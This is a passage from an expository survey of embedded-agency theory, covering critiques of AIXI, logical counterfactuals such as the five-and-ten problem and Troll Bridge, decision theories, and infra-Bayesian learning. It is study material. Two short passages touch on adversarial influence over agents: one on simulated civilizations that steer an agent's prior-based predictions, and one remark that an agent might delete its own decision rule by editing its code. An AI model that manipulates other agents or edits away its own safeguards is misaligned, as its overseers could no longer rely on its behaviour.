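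Wyeth expects a small modification to be enough to handle embeddedness. People thought of their minds as separate from the physical world for thousands of years and survived, partly because pain taught them to protect their bodies. An approximation of AIXI could similarly learn from experience that damage to its hardware stops it from acting as planned. This seems plausible for damage the agent survives, but the anvil would destroy the agent before it could learn from the experience.

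Wyeth considers negotiations with mind readers rare, and notes that people would do badly at them too, since nobody can control individual neurons. An agent that could choose what to think about, as people can, would do about as well as a human. Wyeth concedes that AIXI doesn't cover agents that improve themselves, and probably doesn't capture reasoning with limited computation.

Critics also question the prior. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) starts from the view that a prior expresses assumptions nobody can justify absolutely, so no prior is truly universal. The choice of universal machine is one such assumption, since a strange machine can give a strange hypothesis a very short program. This choice matters less for prediction as data accumulate, but it can affect an agent's actions forever. Leike showed that with a badly chosen machine, AIXI may take the same action at every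 step because it expects disaster from any other.

Wyeth regards this as reasonable, because any agent that fears a fatal mistake will avoid exploring. AIXI still learns to predict the consequences of what it actually does, so its designers could correct its beliefs by supplying suitable experience, provided they know which experience is missing.

Christiano objects that Solomonoff's prior penalizes long programs but not slow ones, so some of its short programs may simulate whole universes in which civilizations evolve. A civilization that wanted to influence an agent using the prior could simulate that agent's world, match its observations so far, and then change what comes next. Wyeth replied that different simulators would change the predictions in different ways, and that every observation without interference is evidence against the idea. A commenter answered that the simulators could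 keep starting new simulations from the agent's latest observations, so their total weight wouldn't shrink over time. Wyeth now finds Christiano's argument plausible, but considers it a needlessly complicated example of how a bad prior can prevent exploration.

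## What would happen if the agent acted otherwise

To choose between two actions, an agent has to compare what would happen if it took each of them, but a deterministic program takes only one. If the program returns 5, PA proves both "if the program returns 10, it gets nothing" and "if the program returns 10, it gets a million dollars", because in classical logic a false premise implies everything. A theory of logical counterfactuals has to pick out the one such sentence that correctly describes what the agent would get by taking the action.

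### The five-and-ten problem

*Embedded Agency* illustrates the difficulty with an agent that can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money:

```
def universe():
    return agent()

def agent():
    for proof in PA_proofs_up_to_some_length():
        if proof ends in "(agent() = 5 → universe() = x) and
                          (agent() = 10 → universe() = y)" with x > y:
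            return 5
    return 10
```

The numbers x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. The agent takes the ten unless it finds a proof that the five is worth more. Yet if the search is long enough, it takes the five. Write A for the agent's output and U for the universe's, and let P be the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0". Ignoring the length limit for now, PA can reason as follows:

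1. □P → A = 5. A proof of P is the kind of proof the agent searches for, with x = 5 and y = 0.
2. A = 5 → U = 5, from the code of the universe.
3. A = 5 → (A = 10 → U = 0), because "A = 10" is false if A = 5.
4. □P → P, from lines 1 to 3.
5. P, by Löb's theorem.

The agent therefore finds a proof and returns 5. "If A = 10 then U = 0" is true because the agent doesn't take the ten, and the agent doesn't take the ten because it has proved this sentence. More thinking wouldn't reveal a mistake, because PA hasn't proved anything false. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Slepnev's post *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Fallenstein with noticing the problem first.

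*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects to line 1 because a sentence can be provable without this particular search ever finding a proof. To answer this objection, we can read □ as "has a proof within the length limit" and use Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem, which gives the same conclusion once the limit is large enough.

The agent also treats the two bills differently, since it needs a proof to take the five but takes the ten by default. If the roles were swapped, the same argument would make it take the ten. But even an agent that treats its actions alike has to search in some order, and *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows that the order alone can cause the failure. The paper's agent tries possible values for each action a, keeps the first value u for which PA proves "if A = a then U = u", and then takes the action with the highest value.

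Suppose this agent tries 0 first for the ten and 5 first for the five. If PA proved A ≠ 10, it would also prove "if A = 10 then U = 0". The agent would keep 0 for the ten and 5 for the five, so it would take the five. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves □(A ≠ 10) → A ≠ 10. PA therefore proves A ≠ 10 by Löb's theorem, so the agent takes the five.

### Repairs for agents that search for proofs

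One fix is for the agent to try short proofs first. This works in the five-and-ten problem because proving "if A = 10 then U = 10" only requires reading the universe's one line of code. But *Embedded Agency* points out that spurious proofs don't get much longer when the universe gets more complicated, since they rely on the agent's code instead. In a universe that is hard to analyze, the shortest proof will be spurious.

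Limiting proof length is no better. Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* objects that the right limit is a "magic constant" that nobody can derive from the universe's code. A commenter suggested ignoring "if P then Q" when a shorter proof shows that P is false or that Q is true. Slepnev replied that someone could tweak the formal system to make some proofs longer than others, so the agent's behavior would depend on details irrelevant to the decision.

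Vladimir Nesov proposed a different rule, known as playing chicken with the universe. If PA proves that the agent won't take some action, the agent immediately takes it. If PA is sound, the rule never takes effect, because the agent would then do something PA had proved it wouldn't. PA therefore can't rule out any of the agent's actions. Suppose PA proved "if A = 10 then U = 0" about an agent with this rule. PA also proves "if A = 10 then U = 10", so it would prove A ≠ 10. The agent would then take the ten, and PA would be unsound.

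Before moving on, an agent with this rule must know that A ≠ 10 has no proof, which no finite search can establish. Slepnev's model therefore gives the agent a halting oracle, which determines whether a sentence has a proof. The oracle removes the arbitrary limit on proof length. It also gives "optimal" a precise meaning, because the agent takes whichever action PA proves to be best, if there is one.

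Benson-Tilsen found that the right search order has the same effect as the chicken rule. If the agent tries the highest possible value first for every action, a proof of A ≠ 10 would make taking the ten look as good as possible, and the agent would take it. A sound system therefore contains no such proof. For this class of agents, the only other strategy that guarantees the best action whatever the payoffs is to start with an imaginary infinite value, which amounts to the chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen still found the chicken rule unsatisfying, because the agent sabotages its own self-knowledge and might delete the rule if it could edit its code.

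Real agents are never certain about their own hardware, but that doesn't solve the problem. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be a disaster, because damaged circuits would cause many other problems. If it goes left for that reason, it has made a mistake, even though all its probabilities are well defined.

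### Updateless decision theory in provability logic

These agents use versions of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A policy assigns an action to each possible observation, and UDT selects the policy that looks best before the agent has observed anything.

In an example from *Embedded Agency*, Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, showing it costs her nothing and hiding it costs 25 cents. But if she always shows low cards, Bob knows that a hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar whenever her card is high. That policy costs 50 cents on average, while always hiding the card costs 25 cents. An agent that follows UDT therefore hides the card, even when it is low.

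Modal UDT is a version for provability logic. Its simplest form has no observations:

```
def agent():
    for u in utilities, from highest to lowest:
        for a in actions:
            if PA proves "agent() = a → universe() = u": return a
    return default_action
```

The agent doesn't need a separate chicken rule, because it tries the highest utilities first. If GL can express the decision problem, a computer without a halting oracle can work out what the agent does.

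The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy is a good test for any theory of counterfactuals. With the payoffs used earlier, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each player 1. The universe calls `agent()` twice, once for each player, and both calls return the same action. PA therefore proves "if the agent cooperates, U = 2" and "if the agent defects, U = 1" from the universe's code alone, so modal UDT cooperates.

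Slepnev's agent similarly takes only one box in Newcomb's problem, where a player can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that contains $1,000. The opaque box contains $1 million if a reliable predictor expected the player to take only that box, and is otherwise empty.

Modal UDT does well on decision problems where GL can prove that the outcome depends only on which action the agent takes, not on how it decides. For every such problem, modal UDT can find the best action if we add to PA a true axiom listing the outcome of each action. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* shows that a strong enough consistency statement works just as well as this axiom, so nobody has to know the outcomes in advance.

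However, no single version of the theory does well on all of these problems. For any decision theory T in this setting, we can construct a problem that computes T's action and gives the best outcome only to agents that act differently. T gets the second-best outcome, while a program that always takes some other action gets the best one. A version of UDT with strong enough axioms can solve the problem designed to defeat a weaker version, but we can construct another problem that defeats the stronger version.

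Modal UDT also has trouble with other players, and a comment on *A simple approach to 5-and-10* describes it as "single player only". Two different reasoners of this kind could not predict each other, so neither could prove enough about the consequences of its actions to choose one.

### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat found a problem that defeats even agents that follow the chicken rule. The original example, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, is a short program whose payoff depends on whether PA is consistent. Demski's post *Troll Bridge* turns it into a story about an agent that wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a "dumb reason", such as an inconsistency in its logic. The premises are:

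- If the agent crosses and PA is consistent, then U = 10.
- If the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, the bridge explodes and U = −10.
- If the agent doesn't cross, then U = 0.
- The agent crosses if and only if PA proves "if the agent crosses, then U = 10".

Let X be the sentence "if the agent crosses, then U = −10". PA can reason as follows:

1. Suppose □X, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. By the last premise, PA proves "if the agent crosses, then U = 10".
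3. Combining this with □X, PA proves that the agent doesn't cross.
4. PA also proves that the agent does cross, because it can check the proof mentioned in line 2 and follow the agent's code. So PA is inconsistent.
5. The bridge therefore explodes, and U = −10.
6. Lines 1 to 5 show that □X → X, so by Löb's theorem PA proves X.

The agent has proved that the bridge would explode if it crossed, so it doesn't cross. A commenter noticed that Demski's version applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses, which isn't valid in general. Line 6 fixes this by applying the theorem only after dropping both assumptions.

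The chain of worlds for GL gives the same result. Let c be the sentence "the agent crosses", so that c ↔ □(c → ¬□⊥). At world 0, every sentence that begins with □ is true, so c is true and ¬□⊥ is false, which makes c → ¬□⊥ false. World 0 is accessible from every later world, so c is false at all of them. □⊥ is also true only at world 0, so the agent crosses if and only if PA is inconsistent.

It makes sense for an agent that acts only on proofs to stay put, because it can't prove that its own logic is consistent. Demski objects to the agent's reason for staying, because it is sure that the bridge would explode when it ought to be uncertain. An agent that uses PA+1 can prove that PA is consistent, so it crosses. But then the troll can check whether PA+1 is consistent instead.

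In the probabilistic version, the agent wrongly refuses to cross the bridge. It takes the action with the higher expected utility, except that it immediately takes any action to which it assigns probability 0. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of this exception. If the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion, crossing has an expected utility of −10, so the agent would cross only because of the exception, and the bridge would explode. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It refuses to cross even if it would lose only a millionth of a point in an explosion and gain 10 from a safe crossing.

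Commenters defended the agent in several ways. One thought the reasoning sounds sane when put differently: if the agent crosses, it must have proved its own consistency, so it is inconsistent and the bridge explodes. Another said an observer who sees the agent start to cross should expect an explosion, but the agent shouldn't reason this way while deciding.

A third commenter noted that the argument depends on what the agent does by default. Demski replied that one can change the troll to match, so that it punishes crossing by default.

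Demski compares the agent to a chess player who could endanger their queen to force checkmate in four moves. The player thinks that only poor players endanger their queen and that a poor player would fail to complete the checkmate, and so rejects a winning move. This reasoning is circular if the move looks bad only because of the mistakes expected to follow it. Demski concedes that the proof-searching agent may not be making this error, but thinks the probabilistic agent is, because it could have crossed the bridge as a calculated risk.

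Giving up the chicken rule would block the argument but allow the much more common spurious proofs to return. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes another solution, which is to stop deriving counterfactuals from provable if-then sentences. The agent could then prove that crossing implies an explosion and still expect to cross safely. In the comments on *Troll Bridge*, Demski suggests the agent should learn such expectations from experience, for example by crossing many similar bridges. Its expectations about an action would have to be accurate whenever it takes that action, but they could contradict what it can prove about actions it doesn't take.

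### Replacing the prover with a logical inductor

Experience is also limited, because an agent observes only the results of the actions it takes. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant describes an agent that faces the five-and-ten problem every day and takes whichever bill a logical inductor assigns the higher expected value. Suppose one trader has most of the money and bets that the ten, if taken, will be worthless. The agent takes the five, so the bet is void and the trader loses nothing. This can happen every day, and the prices still satisfy the definition of a logical inductor.

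Commenters pointed out that proofs would solve this example if the inductor assigned probability 1 to everything already proved and kept its probabilities consistent with propositional logic. The difficulty remains when the agent can't find a proof and has to generalize from experience.

The standard remedy is exploration, where the agent takes each action with a small probability ε regardless of its expected value. It then learns that the ten is worth 10 and almost always takes it. But from exploration the agent learns only what happens when it acts unpredictably. Suppose it plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that predicts its moves and tries to copy them. The opponent can't foresee an exploratory defection, so it cooperates, and the agent scores higher by defecting. The agent learns to defect, and the opponent learns to predict this and defects too.

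Exploration doesn't get the agent across the troll's bridge either, because the troll counts it as another dumb reason to cross. According to Demski, a logical inductor can cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 points each time, and then discover the Löbian proof and stop. Loosening the connection between proofs and prices can block the argument, but then the agent no longer fully trusts what it has proved.

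Logical inductors also have trouble being updateless. An ordinary Bayesian agent can go back to the prior it had before an observation, but a logical inductor has no prior from before its calculations. In Garrabrant's example, the agent knows whether a certain bit is 0 or 1, and a predictor doesn't. If the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward if the predictor expects that it would take the five were the bit 0. The agent would do best to take the five when the bit is 0 and the ten when it is 1. But once it knows that the bit is 0, it sees only that the ten is worth more.

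### Surgery on causal graphs

Causal models avoid impossible premises by changing the model. In these models, an equation determines the value of each variable from the values of its causes. According to *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), we can find out what would happen if a variable had some other value by deleting the variable's equation and putting the new value into all the other equations. In the five-and-ten problem, the equations are A = agent() and U = A. Deleting the first equation and setting A to 10 gives U = 10. This causes no contradiction, because only the deleted equation prevented A from being 10.

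Provable implication doesn't satisfy all the axioms of causal counterfactuals. The post *provability counterfactuals vs three* (2015) tests it against these axioms, including one called reversibility. If "y follows from x" means □(x → y), reversibility requires that if y follows from x and w together, and w follows from x and y together, then y follows from x alone. This fails when x is a tautology and w and y are both ¬□⊥. In that case w and y follow from each other, but PA doesn't prove ¬□⊥ from x alone.

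In the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, the result depends on which equation we delete. Let A₁ and A₂ be the two players' actions. If we delete only the equation for A₁, A₂ stays the same, so defecting gains player 1 a point whatever A₂ is. Agents that use causal decision theory (CDT) reason this way, so two copies that use it both defect.

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Yudkowsky and Soares, adds a variable F for the output of the computation that both players run, with A₁ = F and A₂ = F. Replacing the equation for F with a fixed value sets both actions to that value, so the agent compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection and cooperates.

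Functional decision theory (FDT) has no general rule for drawing the graph. When the agent imagines acting differently, it is supposed to change everything that depends on the output of its decision procedure and nothing else. An exact copy of the agent clearly depends on that output, but it's less clear whether a program that adds one extra step does, or a person who usually reasons the same way. *Embedded Agency* considers the idea that an agent's control over a similar program should decrease as the correlation between them weakens, but gives no rule for how fast. A proof-searching agent can sometimes find its copies on its own by proving that another program always returns the same output as the agent.

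Changing the output of a fixed algorithm also seems to require changing some mathematical facts and keeping others. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) ask in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* which laws of logic would have to fail, and whether the question makes sense.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider this difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians can reason about the consequences of "the twin prime conjecture is false" even though this may be a contradiction. But these mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true. An agent that has proved what it will do is more like someone who knows the conjecture is true and asks what would follow if it were false.

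*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends CDT with a sequence of four problems. In the first, a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. People who enjoy smoking should smoke, because abstaining wouldn't remove the lesion. In the second, the lesion affects which decision rule people use. The third is a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor makes the same prediction for everyone, and the fourth is the standard version. Anyone who disagrees with CDT about the last problem has to say where in the sequence they first disagree.

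The paper argues that FDT should also recommend smoking in the second problem, because it doesn't matter to a smoker what other people with the same decision rule do. A common objection to CDT is that people who take one box end up richer. The paper argues that if this objection has any force, it applies equally to FDT in the paper's own realistic version of Newcomb's problem.

### Conditionals with impossible premises

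The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several theories of ordinary counterfactuals, based on similarity between worlds, sets of premises, conditional probability or causal models. In David Lewis's theory, "if A were true, B would be true" holds if B is true in the possible worlds with A that are most similar to ours. If A is logically impossible, there are no such worlds, so every conditional that starts with A is true, which is the same problem the agent had with classical logic.

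Some philosophers, such as Timothy Williamson, accept that all conditionals with impossible antecedents are true. Others evaluate them using impossible worlds, where some laws of logic or mathematics fail. A standard example involves Thomas Hobbes, who thought he had squared the circle, which is impossible with ruler and compass. It seems true that if Hobbes had secretly succeeded, sick children in South America would not have cared, and it seems false that if he had, they would have been cured. These verdicts require a rule for which impossible worlds are most similar to ours. An agent would need the same kind of rule to distinguish a world where it takes the ten and gets $10 from one where it takes the ten and arithmetic fails.

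Modal UDT already uses something like impossible worlds. PA has nonstandard models, which satisfy all its axioms but contain extra "numbers" besides the ordinary ones. In some of these models, one of the extra numbers counts as the code of a proof that 0 = 1. PA proves a sentence exactly when it is true in all PA's models, so modal UDT evaluates an action by what happens in all the models where the agent takes it. The chicken rule guarantees that at least one such model exists for each action. In Troll Bridge, the agent crosses only in models where PA counts as inconsistent, and the bridge explodes in all of them. A better theory would also have to include a world where the agent crosses and arithmetic is otherwise normal.

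The table compares these approaches on the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Approach | Action against a copy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Modal UDT | Cooperates | PA proves that both players act alike |
| CDT | Defects | Surgery leaves the other player's action unchanged |
| FDT | Cooperates, if the graph has a shared node | Surgery changes both actions |
| Logical inductor with exploration | Defects against an imitator | The imitator can't predict exploratory defections |
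| Lewis's similarity theory | No recommendation | Every conditional about the action not taken is true |

### Is the logic or the question at fault?

The agent that takes the five in the five-and-ten problem errs by acting on the first true conditional it finds. Modal UDT uses the same logic with a different search order and takes the ten. This counts against the view that agents need a better conditional, which the problem otherwise supports because the ten is the obvious answer and people have no trouble taking it. Another reason for the view is that "If A then U" in classical logic only rules out the case where A is true and U is false, and was never meant to express what an action leads to.

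Another view is that the question is confused. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) argues that in a deterministic world nothing could have happened differently. It adds that a good decision process should be deterministic, even if it sometimes recommends choosing at random. On this view, we should ask which program would do best in the agent's place, rather than what a fixed program would get if it returned something else. In the five-and-ten problem, the answer is clearly a program that returns 10, since it gets $10.

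The new question is ambiguous when the agent has copies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection looks best if we replace only one player's program, since the other player's action stays the same, but cooperation looks best if we replace both. We still have to decide which programs count as the same, as FDT also requires. Demski and Garrabrant add that calling counterfactuals subjective wouldn't explain how intelligent agents make decisions.

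Logic seems to be a small part of the problem when the agent appears only once and the payoffs depend only on its action. When the problem includes copies or predictors of the agent, the question is incomplete until someone specifies what else changes with the agent's action. Troll Bridge is the best evidence that better logic is also needed, because its agent has a complete description of the problem and still becomes certain that crossing the bridge would end in disaster, when it needn't.

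Recent work tends to put the missing information into the description of the problem. *Understanding Trust*, Demski's paper on when agents can trust their future selves, avoids treating time and causality explicitly, so the decision problem itself has to specify that changing an agent affects only its future. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) argues that neither causal decision theory nor evidential decision theory, which judges an action by conditioning on it, captures the causal structure of Newcomb's problem. It uses sets of probability distributions instead.

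## Sets of probability distributions in place of a single prior

Most guarantees for Bayesian learners assume realizability, which means that the learner's prior gives the true environment positive probability. Reflective oracles make this assumption hold for agents with unlimited computing time. An embedded agent can't rely on realizability, because a complete description of its world doesn't fit inside the agent.

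A learner whose hypotheses are all wrong may still do well on some sequences. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) describes a learner that treats every sequence as flips of a coin with unknown bias. After h heads in n flips, it gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). If heads and tails alternate, its prediction settles near 1/2, the best approximation it has. If the sequence is instead 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on, its predictions keep swinging and never become accurate, because at the end of each long block it gives a probability of about 2/3 to the outcome that filled the block, and the next block contains only the other outcome.

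A commenter noted that a learner can sometimes identify a hypothesis that it could never compute. For example, one test on a well-chosen graph can distinguish two functions that are both very hard to evaluate in general. Someone replied that this is true but that such cases are contrived. No one could plausibly write down a class of hypotheses that an agent can feasibly learn and that also contains an exact description of the universe.

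Suppose that every even-numbered bit of a sequence is 1, while the odd-numbered bits follow no rule that the learner can represent. People would soon notice the pattern in the even bits without a theory of the odd ones. But each of a Bayesian learner's hypotheses assigns probabilities to the whole sequence, so a hypothesis can gain weight by predicting odd bits correctly by chance. Solomonoff's prior, suitably rescaled, does learn the even bits, but David Matolcsi argues in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* that this should be obvious for a model of learning, not a hard theorem.

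Infra-Bayesianism represents the hypothesis "every even bit is 1" as the set of all probability distributions that make every even bit 1. The set contains every possible theory of the odd bits, and the agent doesn't have to choose among them. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel presented the theory in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, but they now recommend Gelb's five-part tutorial, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, instead. The theory grew out of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, a research program that aims to prove how an AI will behave over time in an environment it doesn't know.

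### Credal sets and the worst case

A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions, so it contains every mixture of its members. Suppose an urn holds 100 red and black balls, of which at most 25 are red. The chance of drawing red is then between 0 and 0.25, and each number in this range gives one member of the credal set. If the agent has no grounds for saying which member is more likely, its uncertainty is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight.

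An agent with a credal set C can judge each action by its worst case:

V(a) = min over P in C of Σ P(o | a) · U(o).

It then takes the action with the highest V(a). *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* gives an example with two slot machines. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Their worst-case expected payoffs are 0.3 and 0.4, so the agent plays the second. An agent with a uniform prior over these ranges would also play the second, since it expects payoffs of 0.5 and 0.6. But if the second machine's range were 0.4 to 0.45, the agent with the uniform prior would play the first machine, while the worst-case agent would still play the second.

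It may seem simpler to treat whatever the agent doesn't know as a fair coin flip. Gelb shows how this can go wrong when another agent knows more. Omega knows the answers to two yes-or-no questions and can predict how its opponent will bet. It asks one of the questions, and the opponent can bet on the answer or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, a Bayesian, gives each of the four combinations of answers a probability of 1/4 and assumes that his bet has no influence on the answer. Each bet looks worth 5 cents to him. But Omega asks a question that Bob will get wrong whenever there is one, so Bob wins only if he would be right about both. His actual average is

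1/4 · $1.10 − 3/4 · $1 = −$0.475.

Ingrid's credal set includes every way Omega might select the question. Every way of betting has a negative worst case for her, and declining is worth 0, so she declines.

### Updating without abandoning the plan

The obvious way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes's rule to each distribution in it. This can make an agent abandon a plan for no good reason, as a variant of an example by Daniel Ellsberg shows. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins $1. Otherwise the agent learns only that the ball isn't yellow, then bets on red or black and wins $1 if it is right.

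Let x be the probability of black, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3. The probability of yellow is then 2/3 − x.

| Plan if the ball isn't yellow | Value before the draw | Value after applying Bayes's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | 1 − x, at worst 1/3 | (1/3) / (1/3 + x), at worst 1/3 |
| Bet on black | always 2/3 | x / (1/3 + x), at worst 0 |

Before the draw, the agent plans to bet on black. After learning that the ball isn't yellow, it prefers red, although it knew that it might learn this. Betting on black was safe because fewer black balls would mean more yellow ones. Bayes's rule discards the case where the ball is yellow, so the agent no longer takes this compensation into account.

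Kosoy and Appel's solution is to attach a constant to each measure. A member of the set is now a pair (m, c), where the measure m need not add up to 1, and the pair values a payoff f at m(f) + c. When the agent observes an event, it changes each pair as follows:

1. It restricts m to the outcomes still possible, without rescaling.
2. It adds to c the expected payoff, according to m, from the outcomes that the observation excluded.

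In the urn example, m assigns 1/3 to red and x to black, and c is 2/3 − x, the value of the yellow branch. Betting on red is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − x), which is 1/3 at worst. Betting on black is worth x + (2/3 − x), which is always 2/3. These values are the same as before the draw, so the agent keeps to its plan.

The full update rule also shifts and rescales all the pairs together, so that a payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a payoff of 1 is worth 1, which doesn't change how the agent ranks actions. If the set contains only one pair, c adds the same amount to the value of every action, and the agent chooses as a Bayesian would. However, an infra-Bayesian agent's beliefs after an observation depend on its utility function, because c records what it would have gained if it had observed something else. Like an agent that follows updateless decision theory, it judges its actions as parts of a policy chosen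 in advance.

### Newcomb's problem as a constraint on policies

Another part of the tutorial, *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, models a perfect predictor without logical counterfactuals. The agent starts with Knightian uncertainty about which policy the predictor expects. If the agent then acts against the predicted policy, the hypothesis assigns a total probability of 0 to everything that follows, which marks a contradiction.

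The tutorial scores outcomes by loss, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). A contradiction has zero probability, so it adds no loss, and an adversary looking for the worst case gains nothing from a false prediction.

| | Predictor expects one box | Predictor expects two boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1 million, loss 0 | contradiction, loss 0 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | contradiction, loss 0 | $1,000, loss 1 | 1 |

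The agent takes one box. The same method makes it pay in counterfactual mugging, where a predictor flips a coin and asks for $100 if the coin lands heads. If the coin lands tails, the predictor gives $10,000 to anyone who would have paid on heads.

The method fails in one version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the second box if and only if it expects that the agent, seeing that box full, would take only that box. The agent's best policy is to take only the second box when it is full. But if the adversary assumes that the predictor expects two-boxing, the box is empty. The agent then never sees a full box, so nothing it does can contradict the prediction, and it learns to expect an empty box.

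This problem lacks a property that the tutorial calls pseudocausality, which requires any worse policy to differ from an optimal one in at least one situation that can occur under the worse policy. If the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake and the game repeats often enough, the agent learns the right policy. Kosoy leans toward accepting the failure in the original problem, because a learner that observes something a hypothesis rules out should reject that hypothesis.

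A critic objected that the theory's designers build in its results by ruling out the false predictions by hand. Kosoy replied that what matters is how a learning agent behaves. An ordinary reinforcement learner can fail to reach the best reward when it faces such problems repeatedly, but an agent with low infra-Bayesian regret reaches it whenever pseudocausality holds.

The 2026 paper with the slot machines also tested an agent on a noisy predictor, with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the other. The agent took one box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which is the best policy. It knew the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so the test involved no learning.

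### What such agents can learn

A hypothesis M now assigns a credal set M(a) to each action a. At every step, the environment may choose any distribution from that set, and its choice can depend on everything that has happened so far. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define regret over T steps as

T · max_a min_{P in M(a)} E_P[reward] − E[total reward],

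for the worst environment that M allows. A class of hypotheses is learnable if a single method keeps regret growing more slowly than T whichever hypothesis in the class is true.

Learning is easy for problems like the slot machines, where the agent can mostly repeat the action with the best average so far and try the others less and less often. Kosoy has also proved learnability for hypotheses with finitely many hidden states, if the agent can always get from any state to any other, whatever the adversary does. Some condition like this is necessary. If one first move leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent doesn't know which is which, no policy has low regret in both cases. Matolcsi notes that neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory has a good account of traps like this.

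Appel and Kosoy's bounds use the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues first defined for ordinary hypotheses. Roughly, it measures how much regret an agent must risk from hypotheses that its observations would barely distinguish from its current beliefs. If the coefficient is small, the agent can always find an action that either earns a good reward or gives it information. In Appel and Kosoy's version, a credal set counts as close to the agent's beliefs if one of its members is close.

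Write dec(ε) for the coefficient when "barely distinguish" means within a distance of about ε. The regret of their algorithm is at most

2T · dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T).

Here β limits the total error of the agent's predictions, α limits how far they overestimate rewards, and δ is the probability that these limits fail. For N hypotheses, β is at most ln(2N/δ), and α grows like √T. The predictions come from a simulated market with a bettor for each hypothesis, plus a pessimistic bettor who profits when the market's reward predictions are too high. According to the announcement, *New paper infra-Bayesian decision estimation theory*, this establishes a close connection with logical induction.

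If good predictions are possible and dec(ε) shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, a class is learnable at a rate T^q with q < 1. If dec(ε) shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm achieves such a rate. For T episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, Appel and Kosoy get regret of about √(H²S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3). Their algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and it isn't known whether a polynomial-time algorithm can also achieve √T.

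*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies a simpler setting without probabilities. The learner predicts a set of possible outcomes, such as the symbols that could come next in a Python file. After "2=" at the start of a file, the only legal symbol is another "=", but after "2==" there are many. A prediction is correct if it contains the symbol that comes next and none that the true hypothesis forbids. The best upper bound a learner can guarantee on its mistakes over N rounds either stays below a constant, grows like √N up to logarithmic factors, or grows like N. Ordinary online learning has only the first and third cases.

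Ambiguity can make learning much slower. With n ordinary hypotheses, a good learner makes at most log₂ n mistakes, but Kosoy gives a class of n ambiguous hypotheses that can force n − 1 mistakes. Each of these hypotheses requires a 1 in one particular place and allows anything elsewhere, so a mistake may rule out only one of them.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Low regret sets a minimum for the agent's reward, but the environment may allow much more. If several hypotheses in the class are true, the minimum comes from the most favorable one. For example, an agent that can learn "this machine pays at least 70% of the time" will profit from it even though "this machine pays at least 10% of the time" is also true.

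An agent's choice can depend on which possibilities go into the same credal set. Suppose a meteor might destroy everything whatever the agent does. If this possibility is in the same set as the ordinary ones, it is the worst case for every action, and the agent has no reason to prefer one action over another. If the meteor is a separate hypothesis with a 10% probability, it contributes the same amount to the value of every action and doesn't affect the choice.

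The 2026 paper measured how much reward an agent loses by being cautious, using two slot machines that pay 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In risky worlds, the player also occasionally loses 1,000 on the machine that pays more often. The infra-Bayesian agent had Knightian uncertainty about whether its world was risky, while the Bayesian agents had a definite prior.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret |
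|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, correct prior of 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, wrong prior of 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, correct prior of 1% | 0.4 |

In a safe world, each play on the worse machine adds 0.4 to the regret on average, so a regret of 39.6 means that the infra-Bayesian agent chose it 99 times. The worst-case rule protected well against a badly wrong prior, but it led to high regret when the danger was rare and a Bayesian agent's prior was right.

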